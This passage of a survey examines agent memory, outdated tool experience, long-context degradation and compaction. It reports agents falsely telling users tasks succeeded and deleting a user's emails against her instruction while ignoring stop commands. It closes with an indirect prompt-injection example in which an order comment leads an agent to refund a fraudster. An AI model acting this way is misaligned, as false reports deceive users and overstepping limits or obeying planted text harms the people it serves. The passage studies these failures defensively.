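4. When a question arrives, CUPMEM bases the answer on active entries and treats stale ones as history. If the question presupposes a stale entry, the system rejects the premise.

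With the same GPT-4o-mini model, the overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the improvement came from the direct and loaded questions. On practical questions, CUPMEM scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system. Without the loaded questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads CUPMEM by about 72% to 64%. A correct list of what has changed is evidently not enough for a good plan, although a stronger model might use it better.

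The memory product Mem0 already merges certain outdated facts when it saves new ones. *StaleBench* measured how often this happens by always picking the oldest surviving entry about a fact, which should be the current one only if the outdated entries are gone. This method found the current fact 0.7% of the time in a store that keeps every version. In one release of Mem0, it found the current fact 35.3% or 14.0% of the time, depending on the test condition, so most outdated facts survived.

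Judging memories carefully is expensive. Chao and colleagues report that CUPMEM costs about $0.37 per test case, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. Xiong and colleagues ran CUPMEM with a larger Qwen model on 60 of the Type II cases. It scored 80.6% but used about two million tokens per case. Their own system, TRACE, which checks memories when an agent returns to work instead of when it saves them, scored 58.9% with a quarter of the tokens.

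CUPMEM also did badly outside the kind of conversation it was designed for. Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents*, compared eight memory systems on four sets of medical questions, each with two models. CUPMEM came last in seven of the eight comparisons. The researchers were testing their own system and had to adapt the others to clinical records. Even so, the result is unsurprising, because CUPMEM's scheme has a single slot for a person's current state of health, and a patient may have several conditions that change independently. Chao and colleagues describe CUPMEM as a targeted prototype and acknowledge that it depends on a scheme fixed in advance.

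### Long conversations and short notes

Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, tested a simpler arrangement than CUPMEM's elaborate store. The agent reads one session at a time and rewrites a short page of notes after each. It never sees the old sessions again, so it has to answer the final question from the notes.

The main test used 78 questions about changed facts from an existing collection of conversations, with about two relevant sessions per question. The notes could contain at most 300 characters, or roughly fifty words. GPT-4.1 mini answered 82% of the questions correctly with the relevant sessions in its context and 63% from its notes. GPT-5.4 did better in both conditions, but its accuracy also dropped, from 92% with the sessions to 77% with notes.

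Patel then tested only GPT-4.1 mini on 25 of the questions, lengthening the conversations from two sessions to about 48. Accuracy fell from 68% to 28%, or from 17 correct answers to 7. Patel then raised the limit on the notes to about 7,150 characters, in proportion to the longer history. The agent got four questions right that it had previously missed, and missed four that it had got right, so accuracy stayed at 28%. With so few questions, a moderate benefit from longer notes could easily have gone undetected.

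Patel attributes the decline to trouble with updates, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the decline itself. The extra sessions covered other topics and didn't change the facts in question again. In one failure, a user had tried four Korean restaurants and the agent answered that the user hadn't mentioned any, so it had lost the fact altogether rather than relied on an old version. Without the same comparison for facts that never changed, Patel can't rule out that ordinary forgetting explains much of the drop.

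Training may help a little. In a single training run, Patel rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for giving the current value in artificial conversations, and its score on the 78 real questions rose from 7 correct to 13. OpenAI, which has far more resources, has also reported progress. Patel cites the company's own test of how well ChatGPT's memory updates time-sensitive information, in which the success rate rose from 9.4% in 2024 to 75.1% in 2026.

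### When a tool changes silently

An agent that has used a tool successfully has a working example in its context or notes. Copying that example saves time as long as the tool still works the same way. *Experience Rot* tested what happens when the tool's behavior changes but it gives no error.

In one run, an agent had scheduled a meeting through a calendar service and listed the participants in a field called "attendees", as the service required. The service then renamed the field to "guests". When the user asked for another meeting, with Grace and Erin, the agent wrote "attendees" again, even though the tool definition in its context now listed "guests". The service accepted the request, ignored the field it didn't recognise and stored a meeting with no participants. The agent told the user it had scheduled the event.

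The experiment used simulated services, but the problem exists in real ones. In the task manager Todoist, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and the lowest in others. *Experience Rot* also cites a study of commercial services in which four of five tested endpoints ignored an undeclared field without returning an error.

The researchers built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. Some changes affected the name of a field, the structure of a request or the permitted values. Others left the form of a request unchanged but altered what a number meant, for example whether weekday 0 was Monday or Sunday. Six models, most of them smaller or faster ones such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, completed the same final tasks under three conditions:

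- With no experience, the agent had done no earlier task.
- With valid experience, it had just completed a similar task on the same version.
- With outdated experience, it had completed that similar task on the other version.

The agents did the earlier tasks themselves, and the researchers kept only the successful attempts. The researchers tested each change in both directions, so neither version was harder overall. Agents could always find the current documentation with one search. In some conditions it was complete, and in others it gave a number's range but not its meaning.

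| Documentation and type of change | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete; a number changes its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete; only the documentation gives the new field or value | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete; the tool definition also lists the new field or value | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete; a number changes its meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |

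When the documentation was incomplete, experience could either help an agent or mislead it. An agent without experience had to guess what a number meant. It might assume that January was month 1, which was right for one version and usually led to failure on the other. Agents with valid experience didn't have to guess, but those with outdated experience used the old meaning in every first attempt. Their 23% success rate came from agents that noticed the error afterwards and corrected it.

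Models varied widely around that average. With outdated experience and incomplete documentation, Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded 93% of the time, GLM-5.3-Flash 40%, and the other four models 2% or less.

Users would seldom have learned of the failures from the agent. It reported the task done in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and in 405 of 438 with incomplete documentation. The service had accepted each incorrect request with the same response it gave to a correct one, which may partly explain the false reports, though they also suggest poor self-knowledge.

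### Why experienced agents stop checking

When only the documentation gave the field names, agents without experience searched it before their first attempt in every run. Agents with experience, whether valid or outdated, searched in at most 6% of runs. They referred to the earlier task equally often in both cases, so they apparently did not distinguish outdated experience from valid experience. In one run, a GLM agent noticed that the current definition no longer listed a field but used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

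The successful models were the ones that checked the results of their writes. In tasks where the tool definition listed the new fields or only the meaning of a number had changed, 97 runs began with the old usage and then read back what the service had stored, and 94 of them recovered. Of the 184 that began with the old usage and didn't read back, 183 failed. Qwen3.8-Flash read back after every write and succeeded in all of these tasks, while MiniMax-M3 never did so and succeeded in 5%.

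The success rate of agents with outdated experience fell as they accumulated more of it, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. By then the agents had stopped searching the documentation.

The same thing happened when the experience was stored outside the conversation. The researchers changed the tasks so that the agent needed information from the earlier task, such as the names of a review panel, and compared four ways of keeping it. Without the earlier task, agents succeeded 3–10% of the time.

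| Where the agent kept its experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|
| In the same conversation | 100% | 47% |
| In a file of notes shown in a new session | 99% | 72% |
| In the three most relevant entries from those notes | 96% | 76% |
| In a reusable script, with notes | 91% | 61% |

Notes did less harm than a full conversation, perhaps because they contain less detail to copy. Agents with notes also searched the documentation more often. Still, 60–73% of the note files recorded the old field or value.

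### What helps

*Experience Rot* tested several remedies on agents with outdated experience in the conversation, including announcing the change, which might be a developer's first idea. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of model calls per task in brackets. Agents with valid experience needed about three calls.

| Addition | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
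|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% (4.0) | 23% (4.8) |
| A version number and a notice of the update | 50% (3.9) | Not tested |
| An instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation first | 29% (4.0) | Not tested |
| The same instruction in the user's message | 99% (3.7) | 25% (5.1) |
| The documentation itself, in the system prompt | 54% (3.5) | Not tested |
| The documentation itself, in the user's message | 99% (2.9) | Not tested |
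| Every write returns the stored record | 79% (4.6) | Not tested |
| An instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% (6.5) | 69% (10.6) |

Whether agents followed an instruction to search the documentation depended heavily on where it appeared. When it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), they followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the final ones. They treated their earlier reading of the documentation as sufficient, which made them even more likely to repeat the old usage. When the same instruction was next to the request, every agent searched. However, searching barely changed the success rate when the documentation was incomplete.

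Of the tested remedies, only reading back the result worked well with incomplete documentation, and it took more than three times as many calls as a task with valid experience. Having the service return the stored record takes fewer calls and requires no instruction to the agent. In 59 of the 77 failures that remained with this change, the record showed the mistake but the agent did not try again. The researchers did not test the simplest fix on the service's side, which is to reject unrecognised fields so that a silent change produces an error.

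These checks also add work when nothing has changed. When the agent's experience was still valid, the instruction to read the documentation increased model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 per task and input tokens by 40%, while success stayed at 100%, so it makes sense to reserve the checks for writes that would be hard to undo or for tools that the agent has not used for some time.

### Histories that researchers write

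Many studies of memory give the agent a history written by researchers or other models. *Experience Rot* compared such histories with the agents' own. After the tool changed, agents succeeded 46% of the time with their own history, 58% with a supplied history that didn't check the result, and 88% with a supplied history that ended with that check. In the last case, the agents had copied the check along with the tool call.

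A benchmark with tidy, careful histories can therefore make agents appear much safer than they are. The experiment also suggests a simple remedy, which is to include a check in the examples an agent keeps. It supports this only for a single earlier task, and a check in an old note might have less influence than one in the current conversation.

All these figures come from small simulated services, short tasks and a minimal harness. Real updates often change several things at once, and some produce errors that would alert the agent. Larger models may also check more often, as Qwen3.8-Flash already did. *Experience Rot* cites a separate test with modified versions of 123 real MCP servers. Agents again did worse after the changes, but in that test, adding a memory module reduced the decline.

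### Tools that swap names

Silent changes are the hardest to detect, but *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a change that leaves evidence. The agents worked with 28 tools whose names were random codes, so they had to learn by trial what each tool did. Between tasks, the software shuffled the names of seven tools among those same seven. An agent that called a familiar name could then get a reply that plainly came from a different tool.

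The researchers counted stale calls, in which the agent used a name that no longer belonged to the tool it had learned. Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.67 per task, Gemini 3.1 Pro 2.75, Claude Sonnet 5 2.33 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93. A low count isn't always a good sign, since GPT-5.4 Mini made almost no stale calls but gave up early and solved no tasks.

The strongest models recovered from the name changes but took more actions. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 episodes of five tasks with or without the changes, but its average rose from 116 to 194 actions per episode. Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate fell from 100% to 90%, and its successful runs took 152 actions instead of 81.

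Much of this effort was avoidable, because the seven names moved in a ring. Suppose the agent needs the tool that reads files, calls its old name, and gets a list of users instead. It can look up the name that the user-listing tool had before and call that next. If it repeats this step, it reaches the file reader after at most six extra calls. Each task needed four of the 28 tools, so the expected cost per task was

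(1 − C(21,4)/C(28,4)) × 6 ≈ 4.25 extra calls

where C(n,4) is the number of ways to choose four tools from n, and the bracket is the probability that at least one needed tool had moved. In the later tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro spent 5.6 times this amount and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 7.5 times. After meeting a changed name, Gemini 3.1 Pro called the next one in the ring about as often as chance would predict. Real updates seldom shuffle names in a ring, so the missed shortcut is less worrying than the repeated calls to names that had already stopped working.

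Persistent memory had mixed effects. Toh and colleagues gave four of the models a table of tools and procedures that they could update. When only names changed, the share of completed episodes rose by an average of 14 percentage points. Stale calls fell from 3.67 to 2.05 per task for Qwen 3.6 27B but rose from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because the model did not remove old entries from the table.

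### Why deleting old memories is not a cure

Outdated experience can do worse than none, but an agent that forgot everything at the end of each session would also lose useful information. In *Experience Rot*, valid experience produced a 100% success rate. When the final task depended on the earlier one, agents succeeded 47–76% of the time with outdated experience and 3–10% with none. In at least 95% of runs with outdated experience, the agent's first attempt contained the right information from the earlier task, such as the participants' names. The failures came from old fields or values that the agent still used. The agents needed to keep the names and look up the field again. Placing the current documentation beside the file of notes reduced the damage from outdated experience from 27 percentage points to 10.

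Xiong and colleagues compared wiping an agent's memory with restoring all of it when the agent returned to a team. On the Type II conflicts, with a Qwen model, restoring everything scored 5.8%, wiping everything scored 15.8%, and TRACE's selective approach scored 52.3%. Wiping does less harm when the agent can easily read the lost information again. On another test, where the shared record included explicit statements of what had replaced what, wiping scored 72.4% and TRACE 65.2%.

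Having a memory can be worse than having none if the system cannot revoke what it has learned. *TEPA* reports this for a test in which the correct behaviour reversed completely.

Marking an entry as outdated avoids both problems. The clinical system that Haghifam and colleagues built moves a superseded fact from an active store to a history, and records the reason and a link to its replacement. A patient's old insulin dose is the wrong answer to a question about today's treatment, but a doctor may need it to understand how the treatment has changed. The system still has difficulty recognising which facts have been superseded. On one test it found only 53.9% of the pairs of old and replacement facts, compared with 28.6% for simple fixed rules.

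Some outdated facts also become true again. The cyclist's leg will probably heal, and an assistant that had deleted its record of her commute would have to ask her about it again.

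## Why long sessions degrade and how they are managed

An agent can go wrong late in a session even if nothing outside has changed and nobody has tampered with its context. The context may have grown too long for the model to use well. The agent may have guessed at a missing fact early on and kept relying on it. Or its own mistakes may have built up in the history it rereads at every step. These causes often act together, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Cutting the context in half, for example, doesn't help if the remaining half contains a wrong guess.

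### Length

*Context Rot* (2025), a report by the search-database company Chroma, measured the effect of length by itself. Chroma hid one sentence in other text and asked 18 models about it, keeping the question and the sentence the same while the surrounding text grew. Accuracy fell as the text got longer, and it fell further when the text included near misses. In one case, the hidden sentence gave the best writing advice someone had received from a college classmate, and a near miss gave advice from a college professor. A programming agent's context often contains similar near misses, such as several versions of the same function.

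*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites 2025 work by Du and colleagues in which performance declined even when the added text was blank space.

Newer models seem to handle long contexts better, at least in agent work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs from their behaviour and train small models. The harness replaced the context with a summary whenever it reached a set length, which the researchers varied from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens. The test covered only a few tasks of each kind, and two effects could be cancelling out, because a lower limit means a shorter context but also more summaries. Still, the runs with the longest contexts did not score noticeably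 lower, as they should have if length alone did serious damage in this range.

Length explained some of the degradation in older models, but not most of it. *FronTalk* (2026), a test in which a user asks for changes to a web page over several turns, found that Claude 4 Sonnet did better with a smaller context window, but still far worse than when it received all the requirements in one message.

### Early guesses

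*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is the study behind Breunig's "context clash" and its average drop of 39%. One of its tasks is split across several messages. The first asks how long it will take before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and later ones add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message has to guess that nothing melts, and may then defend or patch that answer instead of starting again.

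This drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, so length can't explain it. Laban and colleagues also gave models all the pieces as a list in one message, to check that the rewording hadn't caused the drop. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the models could still do the tasks, but much less reliably. Their best results fell only a little, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task widened greatly.

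The effect has since become smaller. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test on newer models and found a drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. In a September study, *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models through the same kind of test. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, compared with 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. Grok scored highest when it received the whole task at once but did not have the smallest loss, so general ability does not fully predict how well a model handles a task that arrives in pieces.

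Not every model degrades much. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering, and at least one kept nearly all of its single-message performance. These experiments simulate a user who explains a task slowly. An agent that discovers facts one tool call at a time is in a similar position, though it can choose to look further before committing itself.

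### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's own errors can mislead it later, as they did the Pokémon agent in the Gemini 2.5 report. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of feedback in a much simpler setting. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

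Even a small, constant error rate limits how long such a run can last. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. It completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ, and this falls to a chosen level s after

H = ln s / ln p

steps. A model that is right 99% of the time has an even chance of a perfect run of 69 steps. At 99.9%, the figure is 693.

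The models' accuracy per step fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the history at a chosen rate and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect, so length alone had little effect on them. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more new mistakes the models made, and this effect was no smaller in larger models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of errors with another error.

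Thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Most agents now run on models that think, so this purest form of the problem probably matters less than it did in 2025. However, agents often can't ignore their earlier conclusions because they have to build on them. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that wrong answers earlier in a conversation could lead models to make mistakes on problems they otherwise solved consistently. This was clearer for GPT-4.1 and small Gemma models than for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

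Li and colleagues tested whether a model's old replies harm its final answer by replacing every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and asking for the final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. In a smaller sample, repeating the word to fill each reply's original length gave almost the same gain as using it once, so the benefit came from removing the content rather than shortening the text.

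That modest average combines large effects in both directions. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, 50.9% of failures turned into successes, but 14.7% of successes turned into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required tool calls but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, presumably because the earlier replies contained usable drafts. Li and colleagues also blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, and in 63.7% of them at least one such change improved the result. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation was almost no help in predicting whether it was the harmful one, so a rule that deletes the oldest text will often delete the wrong text.

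### A token budget

Harnesses have to remove something when the context window fills. Suppose an agent with a 200,000-token window makes 100 tool calls, each of which returns 3,000 tokens. Assume that the standing instructions and tool descriptions take up 10,000 tokens, and that the model writes 200 tokens for each call.

Without management, the context after n calls is 10,000 + 3,200n tokens. After 59 calls it is 198,800 tokens, and the sixtieth result doesn't fit. The whole job would need 330,000 tokens.

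With masking, the harness keeps the last ten results and replaces each older one with a placeholder, here of 50 tokens. After 100 calls the context contains

10,000 + (100 × 200) + (10 × 3,000) + (90 × 50) = 64,500 tokens.

With compaction, suppose the harness triggers a summary once the context passes 180,000 tokens, and the summary takes up 5,000 tokens. The context passes that limit after the 54th call, when it reaches 182,800 tokens. After the summary, the agent continues from 15,000 tokens and finishes the other 46 calls at 162,200, without a second summary.

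| Method | Context after the last call | Tokens the model reads over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| No management | 330,000, which needs a larger window | 16.8 million |
| Masking, last ten results kept | 64,500 | 5.0 million |
| Compaction at 180,000 | 162,200 | 9.3 million |

The last column adds up the input of every model call. Masking has the lowest total, but it can cost more than compaction. It changes an old passage at every step, so the provider can't reuse its work on the text after that passage. If reused text costs a tenth of the normal price, the masked run costs the same as 3.1 million full-price tokens, and the compacted run the same as 1.2 million. A harness can avoid most of this extra cost by clearing results in batches. The harness that Salle and colleagues used clears old results only when doing so frees at least 20,000 tokens.

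A model with a million-token window could finish this job without context management, but it would read more than three times as much text as it would with masking. A job of 400 such calls would exceed even that window.

### Masking

*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of masking. Its harness kept the five most recent observations and replaced older ones with a placeholder. It never masked the agent's reasoning or tool calls, so the agent could still tell what it had looked up. It also kept error messages, because without them agents made more failed attempts to open pages. Fetched pages stayed in a store outside the context, where the agent could reopen them without a new search.

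They tried this with open-weight models on questions that require long searches. The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct answers. BM25 is an old keyword search method, and AgentIR is a search tool made for agents.

| Model | Test | Without masking | With masking | Extra tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | BrowseComp-Plus with BM25 | 28.9 | 35.5 | 32.7 |
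| Qwen3.5-35B | BrowseComp-Plus with AgentIR | 62.9 | 74.6 | 53.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | BrowseComp-Plus with AgentIR | 79.4 | 79.5 | 68.7 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | BrowseComp-Plus with AgentIR | 80.7 | 79.6 | 48.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | xBench, live web | 70.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GAIA, live web | 72.8 | 68.0 | 0.0 |

Masking helped most when a good search tool found the evidence but the model had trouble picking it out. Poor search often missed the evidence altogether. The strongest models could already ignore irrelevant pages, so they had little to gain, and masking sometimes removed a page they needed. For Qwen3.5-35B, masking corrected about three answers for each one it spoiled, whereas for GPT-OSS-120B it spoiled about as many as it corrected.

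The evidence for actual harm is weak. The GAIA percentages fit a set of 103 questions, so the largest loss in the study would be five questions. The extra tool calls are a more certain drawback, since even GPT-OSS-120B made nearly 69 more calls per question on BrowseComp-Plus for no real gain. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models, but their results suggest that masking helps less as models improve.

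They also found that observations made up more than 85% of the context but received only 25.6% of the models' attention, most of it on recent results. The models' own earlier reasoning received 53.7%. The low attention to old observations explains why a harness can usually remove them safely. But masking leaves in place the reasoning that the model relies on most, including any early guess or mistaken conclusion. In the free-shipping example, masking would remove the old threshold but keep the agent's conclusion about who pays postage.

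*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer et al., 2025) compared masking with summaries on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. According to Salle and colleagues, masking matched the share of bugs fixed with summaries and cost less. The sessions were fairly short, though, and both methods kept the original task in the context, so the comparison couldn't show whether summaries lose instructions.

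Anthropic's API offers masking as a feature called context editing. Salle and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that clearing old tool results improved performance on an internal search test by 29%. Outsiders can't check that test. When Salle and colleagues added a similar method to ordinary compaction, they found no clear improvement on any of their three benchmarks.

### Compaction

*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) writes compaction as

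Ĥ = M(H ⊕ c)

where H is the history, c is an instruction to summarise it, ⊕ joins the two texts, M is the model, and Ĥ is the summary that takes the place of H. In practice the procedure is as follows.

1. After each step, the harness compares the length of the context with a threshold, usually 90–95% of the window.
2. Once the context reaches the threshold, the harness adds the instruction to summarise. In the experiments of Salle and colleagues, this asked for the user's lasting requests, constraints and preferences as well as the progress so far.
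3. The model writes the summary while the agent's work waits.
4. The harness starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some harnesses also keep the latest turns or the files in use.
5. When the new context fills up, the model summarises it in turn, including the first summary.

Because of the last step, a detail that one summary omits is usually missing from all later ones.

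Salle and colleagues compared this basic method with four variations. None did reliably better, and some did worse, but only with certain models. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score for reproducing papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed about the same. Removing the model's reasoning before the summary also lowered GPT-5.4's score to 0.43 and made no clear difference to Opus's. A developer who changes the model therefore has to test the method again.

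In one variation, the harness saved the complete history to a file and gave its location in the summary, so the agent could look up anything compaction had removed. This brought no benefit, and the score of GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. This may be partly because an agent won't search an old log without some sign that information is missing. The agents also needed the log less than most would, because their programs and results were already on disk. Salle and colleagues argue that current benchmarks therefore understate the harm compaction does, since an agent can recover nearly everything by rereading its own work.

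GPT-5.3-Codex was also the only model that did better with fewer summaries. It scored 0.38 on papers when the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. It is the oldest model in the comparison, so compaction may do less damage as models get better at writing summaries and continuing work from them.

### Notes, sub-agents and fresh starts

An agent can keep notes in a file as it works instead of waiting for the window to fill. It records what it has finished, what it has decided and what comes next, and rereads the file after a compaction or at the start of a new session. A user can read and correct the file, but agents in Patel's tests did worse with short notes than with the full sessions.

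Rewriting all the notes at once is particularly risky. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes an agent that kept a growing document of lessons from its tasks, which a model rewrote in full at every step. At step 60 the document contained 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had achieved with no document. The paper calls this context collapse, and its remedy is to add and edit individual entries so that one bad step can't erase the rest.

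Sub-agents keep the detail of the work from entering the main context. The main agent writes a brief for part of the job, and the harness gives it to a second agent with an empty context. That agent makes its own tool calls and returns only a short report to the main agent. In the example above, ten sub-agents could make ten calls each. Each sub-agent would end with about 42,000 tokens in its context. If each brief takes 200 tokens and each report 2,000, the main agent would end with 32,000.

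A main agent that delegates work to a sub-agent depends on reports it can't easily check, and the sub-agent knows only the instructions in its brief. If the user has said not to touch the payment code and the brief omits this, the sub-agent doesn't know about the rule. There is still little evidence on whether the benefits of delegation outweigh these drawbacks. Salle and colleagues left a comparison between sub-agents and compaction for later work.

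The last option is to stop and start again. The user or the agent writes a handover with the goal, the user's requirements, the state of the work and any open questions. Someone checks it, and a new session begins with the handover alone. According to The Decoder, Laban's team recommends this when a conversation has gone wrong, starting from a summary of everything the user has asked for. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* offers some support for the advice, reporting that consolidating the conversation fully restored performance for some types of document search.

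A handover is much like a compaction summary, but it can list only what the user asked for, which leaves out the model's earlier answers and any wrong guesses in them. A summary of progress tends to keep those guesses. This is also why it matters that a person checks the handover, since the model may well present its own guesses as facts.

### The deleted emails

Compaction became a public topic in February 2026, when Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of an agent in her inbox. The agent, OpenClaw, was open source, ran on her Mac mini and took messages from her phone. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, her instruction was "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to."

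The agent began to delete emails anyway. A screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, telling it to stop at 6:02 and typing "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while it kept running commands. She had to run to the Mac mini and end the program there. The method had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction.

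Reports differ on how much the agent deleted. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. A speaker quoted by Ahmed (2026) in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* said that it deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete. Hundreds is more plausible than the entire inbox, because one command in the screenshot was meant to move everything older than 15 February to the trash, except for emails on a list to keep.

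The explanation is based on Yue's account, which she didn't consider complete. Windows Central quotes her as saying that she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, and that she might have missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, because those messages came later. They may have waited in a queue until the agent finished its current commands, in which case the harness was also at fault.

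In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could have had this effect. They gave an agent based on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a mailbox and nearly the same instruction, and compacted the context when it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, but did not give it permission to delete anything. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

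The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction (37%). Losing the instruction made deletion far more likely, although most agents that lost it still didn't delete anything.

### How often summaries lose instructions

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 instructions of this type in chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks of about 100,000 tokens. Each instruction appeared once, at the start. The summaries kept 17% of the instructions on average. GPT-5.4-mini, which they tested on longer contexts, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting.

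The 17% probably overstates the problem for ordinary use. Most of the summarising models were small or medium-sized, and the researchers made each long chat by joining about 128 separate conversations. A summariser might reasonably drop an instruction from the first conversation as outdated, even if the instruction referred to the rest of the session. But losses were also high for 126 constraints taken from real reports of software problems, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

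Salle and colleagues found a much lower rate of loss in 44 real sessions between users and Claude Code, where 81% of 269 constraints survived the next summary. Summaries lost only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. If a summary omits a required feature, the agent may still find it in the code it has written, but that code will contain no trace of a request to leave a certain folder alone.

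Summaries also lose more instructions as a session goes on. In Salle and colleagues' programming task, the prompt contained three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. The average number missing per summary ranged from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so the omissions didn't cause it.

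Wang and colleagues found that summaries of shorter contexts keep more instructions. On the tool-using sessions, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens. Compacting earlier may therefore preserve more instructions in each summary, but it also produces more summaries, and each one can lose a rule for good.

### Pinned instructions and enforced limits

The direct solution is to keep the user's instructions out of the summary. Wang and colleagues built a component that collects them separately and adds them, unsummarised, to each compacted context. More than 90% of the instructions survived in all three settings, and in tests of behaviour the model complied 93.4–96.3% of the time. Asking the summariser to pay special attention to the instructions worked less well, and in the chats it still kept fewer than 40% of them.

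If the user later allows the agent to delete newsletters, the harness has to update the pinned instruction, which is now stale. The component that pins instructions also has to take them only from the user, or it could pin one that an attacker planted.

An agent can break a current instruction even when it is in the context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites a study by Gamage in which agents followed prohibitions less as a conversation went on, even though the prohibitions were still in the context.

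The harness can use ordinary software to enforce limits on actions that would do real harm. For example, it can block each email deletion until the user approves it, whatever the context contains. Such a rule still applies in full after the context has been summarized or the history has grown long. A stop command can work the same way, by ending the agent's run directly instead of adding another message for the model to read.

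The limit has to cover every way the agent can perform the action. Yue's agent deleted emails by typing commands into a terminal, so an approval step on a separate "delete" tool would not have stopped it. Read-only access to the mailbox would have. Many instructions can't be enforced this way, though. A harness can block changes to a folder, but it can't easily check whether the agent is keeping its code simple or explaining its plan first. Pinning such instructions is the best protection available, and the user still has to check the work.

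## Instructions hidden in external content

Nobody tampered with Summer Yue's inbox before her agent began deleting emails. But anyone who knew her address could have sent a message with instructions for the agent, which would have read it along with the rest of her mail. Such a message would be an indirect prompt injection.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves web pages or emails, a stranger can write part of the model's prompt without having any access to the application. In the online shop, an attack could go like this:

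1. A fraudster places an order. In the delivery comment, he writes an instruction to refund the order in full to a different card.
2. The owner asks the agent which of the day's orders need special delivery.
3. The harness fetches the orders and adds them to the context, including the comment.
4. The model takes the comment for a request it should carry out and calls the refund tool.

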